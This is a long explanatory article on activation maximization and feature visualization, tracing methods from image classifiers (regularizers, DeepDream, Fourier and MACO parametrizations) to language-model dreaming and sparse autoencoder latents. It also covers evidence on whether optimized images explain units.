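# Activation maximization and feature visualization, from image models to language models

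## Units, activations and tokens

Activation maximization is a technique for trying to learn what the parts of an artificial neural network detect. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and searches for the input that makes it respond most strongly. The technique developed in image models, where the search can adjust pixels by gradient ascent, and researchers call it feature visualization when they use it to show people what a part detects. The language-model version, called dreaming, came later and proved harder because text consists of discrete symbols that cannot be changed by small amounts. In both settings the results remain open to doubt, because the input that most strongly activates a part may look little like the inputs it ordinarily responds to.

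Call any such part a unit, and the number it outputs for a given input its activation. Units come in several kinds.

### Neurons, channels and directions

The simplest unit is a neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 1, the sum is 3, and so is the neuron's output, called its activation. If the last weight were −1, the sum would be −3 and the activation would be zero. Training sets the weights, and a person can sometimes interpret them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars, with weights that favour wheels at the bottom of its input area and car windows at the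 top.

InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each neuron has copies across the image. A channel is the full set of these copies. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that laid out the method for images, writes a neuron as layer[x, y, z] and a channel as layer[:, :, z], where x and y give the position and z identifies the set of weights. Most of the article's pictures maximize channels, because what the weights detect usually matters more than where they detect it.

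A direction is more general than a neuron. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector $h$ in the layer's activation space, where each neuron is one axis. Any other vector $v$ of length one is a direction in this space and also defines a unit, whose activation $h \cdot v$ is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Such combinations can be interpretable. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic. It also reports that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

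Training has some reason to align meaningful properties with individual neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each axis separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* with a purely linear network, which computes $hW_1W_2$. Inserting any rotation $O$ and its inverse gives $hW_1OO^{-1}W_2$, which changes the intermediate coordinates but not the output, so the layer's axes have no special status. A ReLU between the two matrices breaks this equivalence.

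### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model reads tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A one-hot vector can represent a token with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, set to 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The model itself works with the token's embedding, a much shorter vector of real numbers stored as a row of a matrix $W_E$.

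Looking up a row of this matrix is the same operation as multiplying by a one-hot vector. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "cat", "sat" and "mat", with embeddings two numbers long:

$$e_{\text{sat}}W_E = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 1.0\\ -0.5 & 0.3\\ 0.7 & 0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros remove the first and third rows, and the 1 copies the second. Writing the lookup as a multiplication is useful because, as *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains, a multiplication has a derivative, unlike a lookup. A researcher can therefore compute how a unit's activation would change if the entries of the one-hot vector shifted slightly, even though no text corresponds to the shifted vector.

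From the embedding onwards, a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) keeps one running vector for each token position. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving out some normalization steps, the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{k} + m_i^{k}\right)$$

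where $h_i^0$ is the embedding, $a_i^k$ is what the attention part of layer $k$ adds and $m_i^k$ is what the feed-forward part adds. Attention brings in information from the same or earlier positions. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and it contains the neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own weight vector, applies the nonlinear function, and uses the resulting activation to scale a second vector, which goes back into the stream.

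Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. A single feed-forward part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to this shared channel. Layers only add to the stream, and no nonlinear function acts on it, so the rotation argument applies. Its individual coordinates are therefore poor candidates for study, and researchers who want units in the stream have to find directions.

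Unlike an image, a passage of twenty tokens gives each unit twenty activations, one per position, and each depends on the tokens up to that point. To give a unit a single activation for the whole text, one has to pick a position or combine several. Cardoso and colleagues use the activation at the last position.

### More features than dimensions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that this neuron isn't detecting a subtle property common to cats and cars, because the visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. Polysemanticity is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations,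 English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Activation maximization may find only whichever of these four kinds of text activates the neuron most strongly.

The leading explanation is that the input has more features, or properties worth tracking, than a layer has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to show that the features then cannot each have their own neuron. The network can still give each feature its own direction, as long as the directions don't have to be perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition.

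To produce superposition deliberately, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to pass five artificial features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

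Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. When one feature is fully on, interference therefore produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour's direction, even if that neighbour is absent. The readings along the other two directions are −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. As long as features are rare, two of them seldom occur together and the errors stay tolerable. If the pentagon is placed with one feature along the first axis, the five features have coordinates of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 on that axis. A neuron aligned with it responds to three different features, even though each feature has a definite direction.

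A two-dimensional example also understates how many distinct directions can fit in a larger space. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

The paper says it is very unclear which of the toy model's results generalize to real networks. Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction can therefore favour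 the neuron that fires for two features.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

If features are directions, the practical problem is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that attempts this. Researchers train it on activation vectors collected from the first network, whose weights they leave alone. In the basic version that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, an encoder turns an activation vector $h$ of length $d$ into a longer vector $z$ of length $m$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

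$$z = \text{ReLU}(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the entries of $z$, pushes most entries to zero. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs each vector from only a few of the many directions in its dictionary. Each entry $z_j$ is a latent, and row $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent is a unit like any other, since we can feed in a text and read off $z_j$.

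Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents and looked most closely at one with 4,096. Its latents were considerably easier to interpret than the neurons, though Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether the model is really composed of such features or they merely describe it well. Training a dictionary also takes a lot of data. According to Shu and colleagues, training the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took 4 billion tokens for those with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with a million.

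### Scanning a corpus or constructing an input

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of some unit on input $x$. One way to learn what the unit responds to is to run the network over a large corpus, record $f(x)$ for every passage and read the passages with the highest values. These are dataset examples. The other way is to construct an input, which means looking for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} f(x)$$

over all possible inputs, whether or not anyone has ever written them. Both methods maximize the same function. They differ in where they look, and the second space contains the first, so the true maximum can never be lower than the best dataset example. (A search may well fail to find the true maximum.)

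Scanning a dataset shows how a unit responds to real inputs, at moderate activations as well as extreme ones, which helps to reveal polysemantic units. Dataset examples cannot separate what drives a unit from what happens to accompany it. A constructed input gives evidence about causes, because the search added everything in it to raise the activation.

Suppose that every recipe in a corpus is in French, and everything else is English news. Some unit fires on the recipes. Three hypotheses fit:

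| Passage | In the corpus? | Unit detects French | Unit detects recipes | Unit needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | yes | fires | fires | fires |
| English news | yes | silent | silent | silent |
| French news | no | fires | silent | silent |
| English recipe | no | silent | fires | silent |

The first two rows are identical under all three hypotheses, so scanning this corpus can't distinguish between them. The last two rows would, but the corpus has no examples of them. A constructed input can fill that gap. If the unit detects French, cooking words don't increase its activation, so several runs from different starting points should produce French text on many subjects. A single run that produced a French recipe would not be enough to decide, because the subject could be chance.

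The example is artificial, but Cardoso and colleagues give this kind of confounding, between a concept and the language of the text, as a reason to construct inputs, and dataset examples have also misled researchers studying real language models. Anyone who suspects the problem can write an English recipe and test it by hand, so constructing inputs is useful mainly when nobody has thought of the right test.

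Scanning a corpus, however, takes less compute than construction when many units are studied. One pass over the corpus yields activations for every unit in the network, whereas construction needs a new search for each unit. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out this difference in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, and their settings allow a rough estimate of its size. Their search runs for 300 rounds, each testing 32 variants of each of 8 prompts, all 12 tokens long. That comes to 921,600 tokens per unit, excluding the gradient computations. By this estimate, scanning a corpus of a billion tokens takes less compute than construction only when more than about 1,085 units are studied.

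The break-even point is probably lower in practice, because one search per unit is seldom enough. When Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on a single neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. With ten runs per unit, the scan becomes more efficient at about 110 units.

The gap is large for whole dictionaries. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per search on one graphics processor. At that rate, searching a dictionary of 16,000 latents would take about 15 days, and searching one such dictionary for each of the 26 layers of their model, Gemma 2 2B, would take more than a year. The scan for these latents has already been run, and Neuronpedia publishes the dataset examples. But a scan covers only the units that were recorded. A researcher who wants to study a new direction or a combination of latents needs either the stored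 activations or another run over the entire corpus. An 80-second search takes little compute compared with that run.

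## Activation maximization in image models

Images suit this kind of search because an image is a list of numbers, and each number can change by any small amount. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the input size of the classifier CaffeNet, consists of 154,587 numbers. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, also gives the derivative of a unit's activation $f$ with respect to every one of them in a single backward pass. The search repeats one step:

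$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training uses derivatives to change the weights, whereas activation maximization uses them to change the image while keeping the weights fixed.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows three stages of a run. The unit is a sparse autoencoder latent in the image classifier ResNet-18, and it responds strongly to photographs of golf balls. The first image is random noise. Circles then emerge, and in the final image they have the texture of golf balls. The search used only derivatives from the trained network, with no photograph of a golf ball. A run usually has a fixed number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000, and *Feature Visualization* used 2,560. A run may stop at a local peak, since a deep network's activation can have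 many.

Flovik's run also used several regularizers, without which it would probably have produced noise. An example with a unit small enough to calculate by hand shows why.

### A linear unit worked by hand

In a strip of four pixels, each value $x_i$ is a pixel's difference from average brightness, so negative values are darker than average. A unit with weights $w = (2, -1, 2, -1)$ has the activation $f(x) = w \cdot x$, whose gradient is $w$ everywhere. Each step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta w$ to the strip and raises the activation by $\eta\|w\|^2 = 10\eta$, so repeated steps can raise it without limit.

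To get a maximum at all, one has to limit the size of the input. If its length $\|x\|$ must equal $\rho$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $w \cdot x$ is at most $\|w\|\rho$, and the strip that reaches this value points in the same direction as the weights:

$$x^{*} = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

With $\rho = 2$, the best strip is $(1.26, -0.63, 1.26, -0.63)$, with an activation of 6.32. It alternates between bright and dark.

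Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness. Suppose that all natural strips are nearly uniform, with values close to $(c, c, c, c)$. The unit's activation on them is about $2c$, so on natural images it measures brightness. A uniform strip of the same length as the optimum, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, gives an activation of 2, less than a third of the maximum. The unit would therefore look like a brightness detector in a scan of a corpus, but like a stripe detector under activation maximization.

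Splitting the weights into two patterns explains the disagreement:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1) + \tfrac{3}{2}(1, -1, 1, -1)$$

The stripe pattern has three times the weight of the uniform one. But natural strips contain almost no stripes, so the weight has little effect on the output for them, and training creates little pressure to reduce it.

### Noise and adversarial examples

Unconstrained searches in deep networks also produce patterns not found in photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image that maximizes CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output. CaffeNet classifies the image as a bell pepper, but it looks like high-frequency noise, with values that change sharply from one pixel to the next.

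The same search can start from a photograph. A small change to the photograph may then be enough to make the network misclassify it, and the result is called an adversarial example. As the textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out, both techniques maximize a unit and differ in the starting image. Zhu and Cangelosi used gradient ascent in this way to turn a ladybug into a "monarch butterfly" for two classifiers. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they let no value move by more than 0.01 for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, or by more than 0.05 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. (A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.)

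Linearity accounts for part of this sensitivity. Adding a faint ripple to the uniform strip gives $(1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8)$ and raises the activation from 2 to 3.2. The effect grows with the number of pixels. Suppose a linear unit has 154,587 weights, each 1 or −1 at random, and the image's values are all about 1 in size. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 393, the square root of their number. If every value then moves by 0.01, or about one percent, in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes all add up and the activation rises by 1,546, about four times the original total. Real networks aren't linear, but they are close to linear for small changes in the input.

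Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, tentatively trace the noise's high frequencies to the first layer of a convolutional network, which contains edge detectors for coarse and fine patterns. On photographs, the five coarsest detectors had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. For the next layer to use both kinds of signal, its weights on the fine detectors may have to be larger. Derivatives pass back through the same weights, so each optimization step would favor fine patterns. *Feature Visualization* points instead to operations that shrink the image between layers and leave a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives. Both mechanisms could operate at once.

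### Regularizers as log-priors

A regularizer keeps the search away from such images, and doing so requires some assumption about which images are plausible. Nguyen and colleagues express the assumption as a probability. Let $p(x)$ be the prior, which says how probable an image is before anyone consults the network, and let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $y$ given that image. The logarithm of their product is a sum:

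$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y|x) + \log p(x)$$

Following the derivative of both terms, with some random noise added, gives a more general update rule:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial x} + \epsilon_2\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the class more probable, the $\epsilon_2$ term makes the image more plausible, and the noise makes repeated runs differ. Setting $\epsilon_2$ to zero is equivalent to using a prior that treats static as being as likely as a photograph. A penalty $R(x)$ subtracted from the activation serves as $-\log p(x)$, and a fluency penalty does the same for text in language models.

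A hidden unit does not define a probability $p(y|x)$. Nguyen and colleagues construct one by applying the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, to all the activations in the layer. Most methods maximize the raw activation instead. The theory then does not determine how strongly to penalize an implausible image relative to the activation, so the researcher has to choose.

### From fixed norms to blurring, 2009 to 2015

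Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. After each step, they rescaled the input to the average norm of the training examples, the same constraint as in the four-pixel example. They note that for first-layer units the resulting input is proportional to the unit's weights, which researchers could already display. The method also worked for deeper layers, where some units' preferred inputs looked like parts of digits or corners.

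Nine random starts for the same unit mostly led to the same pattern. This surprised the researchers, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have many peaks. With image patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the results no longer agreed. The researchers suspected that the method had worked earlier because their images were so simple.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took it to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the training used labels, they knew which output unit stood for which class, and could check whether its image looked like a goose or a dumbbell. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty:

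$$\arg\max_x\; S_c(x) - \lambda\|x\|_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ before the softmax. The images had recognizable parts of the objects, often repeated across the picture.

This penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior that treats every pixel as independent. A typical sample from such a prior looks like television static, so the penalty rules out extreme values but not noise. With $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the four-pixel unit's optimum is $w$, which is still striped and gives an activation of 10.

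Simonyan and colleagues maximized the score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They tried maximizing the probability as well, and got poorer images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest another reason for this. If $s_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $a_i$ its score, then

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x} = s_i\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

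With 1,000 classes, $s_i$ may start around 0.001, and this factor makes the steps a thousand times smaller. The derivative of $\log s_i$ lacks the factor, and Nguyen and colleagues report that maximizing the logarithm works well. *Feature Visualization* found no such benefit from an equivalent reformulation, so it is unclear whether this helps in general. Maximizing raw scores also has a drawback, because an image that maximizes "hartebeest" is likely to also activate "impala", another antelope.

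Yosinski and colleagues turned the regularizer into an operation $r$ that they applied after each step:

$$x \leftarrow r\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)$$

This allows regularizers that cannot be written as a penalty formula. They used four: shrinking all values slightly, blurring the image, zeroing pixels with small values, and zeroing pixels that contribute little to the activation. They estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by the derivative of the activation with respect to that pixel, because removing each pixel in turn would have taken too long.

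The Gaussian prior doesn't account for the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Blurring does, and so does a total-variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbours. For the four-pixel unit, we can subtract both the earlier penalty and the sum of squared differences between neighbours, counting the two ends of the strip as neighbours. The optimum becomes $(0.67, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33)$, a bright strip with a ripple, and its activation falls from 10 to 2. The unit is the same, so the drop comes entirely from the new assumption about which strips are plausible. In real images, this assumption also suppresses sharp edges, even though they are natural.

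To combine the four operations, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random settings and kept four that gave recognizable images in different styles. They report that one can nearly always guess the class from a set of these images, but they chose the settings by looking at the results, which weakens this evidence. Still, the beetle images had structure that spanned more than 100 pixels. The regularizers alone could not have produced it, because blurring only relates nearby pixels, so it must have come from the classifier. The classifier had therefore learned more than the local textures that would often be enough to tell classes apart.

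### DeepDream and random transformations

In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, presented a related technique on Google's research blog. It became known as DeepDream after the code that they released two weeks later. It maximizes a whole layer at once and can start from a photograph. The objective is the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations $a_k$, and its derivative is

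$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_k a_k^2 = 2\sum_k a_k\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x}$$

Because of the factor $a_k$, a unit with an activation of 4 influences the next step four times as much as it would with an activation of 1. The search thus amplifies whatever the layer already detects. If a patch of cloud slightly activates a channel for dog faces, the patch becomes more like a dog face, which activates the channel further. DeepDream reveals little about any single unit, and it became famous largely for its pictures. *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the post that accompanied the code, remarks on the art that the process had generated.

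The same work introduced a regularizer that others kept using. It shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the search maximizes the average activation over many shifts. This favors patterns that still produce high activation when moved slightly, as most objects in photographs do. Later versions added small rotations and changes of scale.

For the four-pixel unit, moving the strip along by one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping around to the front, turns $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ into $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$. This lowers the activation by as much as the original pattern raised it, so stripes contribute nothing to the average activation over the two positions. With the same Gaussian penalty as before, the optimum is the uniform strip $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$.

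### Searching through a generator network

The priors so far are simple rules that people wrote down. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a learned one. They trained a second network, the generator $G$, to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. To visualize a unit, they searched for a code $h$ instead of an image:

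$$h \leftarrow h + \epsilon_1\frac{\partial f(G(h))}{\partial h} - \epsilon_2\frac{\partial R(h)}{\partial h}$$

Gradients pass back through the network under study and then through the generator. Each optimization step changes many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from photographs. The method effectively assigns zero probability to any image the generator cannot produce.

The resulting images had natural colours and whole objects, whereas earlier methods might scatter pieces of bell pepper across the picture. But a generator that can draw a good bell pepper might draw one even if the classifier detects only shiny green skin. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged this risk and tested for it by training CaffeNet on photographs with their colour channels swapped. The generated images had the swapped colours, although the generator had learned from ordinary photographs. This shows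 that the generator does not override the network for colour, but it doesn't show the same for shape, where the concern is greater.

Researchers can also use an optimized image to design a test that does not depend on the generator. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", but the search produced branches without birds. They then removed the bird from a real photograph of one on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. For a network that recognizes activities in video, the search produced sets of unrelated frames. Shuffling the frames of real videos barely changed the network's predictions, which suggests that it made little use of frame order.

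### Optimizing in a Fourier basis

*Feature Visualization* (2017) produced detailed images without a generator by changing the coordinates of the search. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to patterns that alternate at every pixel. The slow waves are much stronger in photographs, so the article writes the amplitude of wave $k$ as $c_k = s_k z_k$, where $s_k$ is larger for slow waves, and searches over $z$. It also changes the coordinates for colour, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together.

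If $g_k$ is the derivative of the activation with respect to $c_k$, the derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $s_k g_k$. A step of plain gradient ascent in $z_k$ then moves the amplitude by

$$\Delta c_k = s_k\,(\eta\,s_k\,g_k) = \eta\,s_k^2\,g_k$$

A wave with a tenth of the scale moves a hundredth as fast. For the four-pixel unit, stripes initially grow three times as fast as overall brightness. If stripes get a scale of 0.1 and brightness a scale of 1, brightness grows about 33 times as fast as stripes, and the strip looks plausible for most of the run. (The article used Adam, an optimizer that evens out step sizes, so the difference there would have been closer to a factor of $s_k$ than $s_k^2$.)

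This change of coordinates doesn't alter how strongly any image activates the network, so it isn't strictly a prior. Given enough time, the four-pixel search would still end in stripes. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima. The paper's images also depended on random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 percent. Across the layers of InceptionV1, the images progress from edges to textures, patterns, parts and finally objects.

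In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that this recipe fails on newer networks. They used it to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and compared the average strength of each wave with its strength in photographs. The optimized images had far more energy at high frequencies than the photographs.

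Their own method, MACO, fixes the strengths. Each wave has a magnitude $r$, which says how strong it is, and a phase $\varphi$, which says where its crests lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the search keeps control over what matters most for recognition. High-frequency noise cannot build up, however long the search runs. If natural strips had a brightness of 1 and stripes of 0.1, the four-pixel unit's optimum would be $(1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)$.

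Fel and colleagues scored images by their distance from photographs of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. For the vision transformer ViT, the distance fell from 1,817 with the 2017 method to 1,097 with MACO. MACO's images also transferred better to other classifiers. VGG16, an older network, assigned 90 percent of the MACO images made for ResNet50V2 to the intended class, compared with 20 percent of those made with the 2017 method.

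The distance score favours MACO by construction, because MACO's constraint copies a property of photographs. The agreement of other classifiers is better evidence, but it shows only that an image looks like its class. Testing whether the image explains the unit calls for experiments with people. Fel and colleagues note that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature. Fine waves are weaker than average in a photograph of clear sky and stronger in one of gravel, so the constraint also excludes nearly every real photograph.

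More plausible images also activate units less. For FlexiViT, another vision transformer, MACO's images reached a class score of about 5. Removing the random crops raised the score to 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs at each step. A regularized image is therefore a compromise between plausibility and activation rather than the input that activates the unit most, and a different prior would have produced a different image.

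### Units with several preferred patterns

Even with a good prior, each run of the search produces only one image, and different random starts often lead to similar images. For example, a unit's activation might peak at 10 for golf balls and at 9 for footballs. A researcher who keeps only the image with the highest activation would miss that the unit also responds to footballs.

*Feature Visualization* handles this by optimizing several images together and rewarding them for being different. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer is active in the same places:

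$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}[x, y, i]\cdot\text{layer}[x, y, j]$$

The sum runs over all positions, so moving an object to another part of the picture makes little difference. To compare images, write the matrix of image $a$ out as one long vector, scale it to length one and call the result $u_a$. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, and the diversity term is minus the sum of these similarities:

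$$C = -\sum_{a \neq b} u_a \cdot u_b$$

If two images optimized for the ball unit both show golf balls, and the diversity term has weight $c$, their total is $20 - 2c$, because the sum counts the pair twice. If one shows a football instead and the similarity between the two is 0.2, the total is $19 - 0.4c$. The mixed pair has the higher total once $c$ exceeds 0.625. At the same similarity, a pattern with a peak of only 3 would need a weight of nearly 4.4. At such weights the images may differ only because the term rewards difference, and the article reports that the term can add unrelated details such as eyes.

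Adding a diversity term to the optimization corrected at least one interpretation of a neuron. Without the term, the image for a neuron in InceptionV1 had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. With it, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. Dataset examples supported the fur interpretation, including a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For a neuron in a later layer, the term produced images of several kinds of ball.

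In these cases the patterns have something in common, which the extra images help to identify. For another neuron, the images showed cats, foxes and cars, which have nothing obvious in common. The diversity term can therefore reveal that a unit is polysemantic, but it cannot separate the features the unit responds to. The article suggests, based on such cases, that neurons may be the wrong units to study.

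Dataset examples can miss patterns too. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine most activating photographs all show dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in live video, and its optimized images contained traces of flowers. The nine photographs show only the strongest activations, so they may leave out patterns that activate the channel more weakly.

### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoder latents

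Zhu and Cangelosi applied the Fourier method to three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. For the ladybug class, all four networks produced red and black spots. MobileNet, the smallest, repeated the insect across the picture, while the transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image, and note that larger models also seem to produce more abstract images. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the only transformer was also the largest model, with 86 million parameters compared with MobileNet's 4.2 million. The search method may also have contributed, since Fel and colleagues found excess high frequencies when they used a similar method on a vision transformer.

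Zhu and Cangelosi treated each coordinate of the hidden state in the transformer's intermediate layers as a channel. These residual stream coordinates have no special status, so some of the images may be hard to interpret simply because the units are arbitrary.

Sparse autoencoder latents are an obvious alternative, and maximizing one requires no new method, since derivatives can pass back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through the network. Flovik did this for the golf-ball latent, using norm and total-variation penalties and random transformations. But the network had only ten classes and the latent was active mainly for one of them, so the image added little to what the class label suggested. A latent shared by churches and petrol pumps would have been a harder test, but Flovik interpreted that one from its most activating photographs, which contain tower-like structures. For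 the vision transformer in the same study, Flovik used maps of the image regions that influence each latent.

Other recent work on vision transformers also relies on real images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) displays the patches that activate each latent most, because latents in early layers often respond to a single patch and a full photograph would not show which one. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, warn that these patches can also mislead. Attention moves information between patches, so the patch where a latent is active may not contain what activated it. They trace each activation back to the patches that caused it, then insert those patches into images to check that the activation returns. One latent was active on open mouths but also required eyes and a nose, and they call it a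 "roaring face" feature.

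## Whether an optimized image explains a unit

Suppose an image optimized to activate a unit is full of feathers. A researcher who concludes that the unit detects feathers relies on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the image activates the unit strongly. The second is that a person who has seen the image can predict how the unit will respond to new ones. The third is that the network processes the image much as it processes photographs of feathers, so the image shows how the unit works on ordinary input.

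The claim about activation is nearly always true, because the search maximizes activation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that optimized images activated channels of InceptionV1 about ten times as strongly as photographs did. When they stopped the search at the activation level of photographs, the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The recognizable content therefore seems to emerge mostly at activations that the unit never reaches in ordinary use, which is a reason to test the other two claims separately.

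### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested how well people could predict a channel's activations. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that gave it very low activations. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, would activate it more. The reference images were either optimized with the method of *Feature Visualization* or taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a third condition, participants saw no reference images.

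Ten people who knew this kind of network did the task for 45 channels. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With optimized images they scored 82 percent, so the images carry information about the channel. With photographs, which had been intended only as a baseline, they scored 92 percent and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and the experts did no better than the others. With one reference image, participants answered correctly 73 percent of the time when it was a photograph and about 65 percent when it was an optimized image. With all 18 images, the figures were 91 and 72 percent. The first experiment had also included some channels that people had picked as especially interpretable, and these were not significantly easier than random ones, so an unlucky choice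 of channels doesn't explain the weak results for optimized images.

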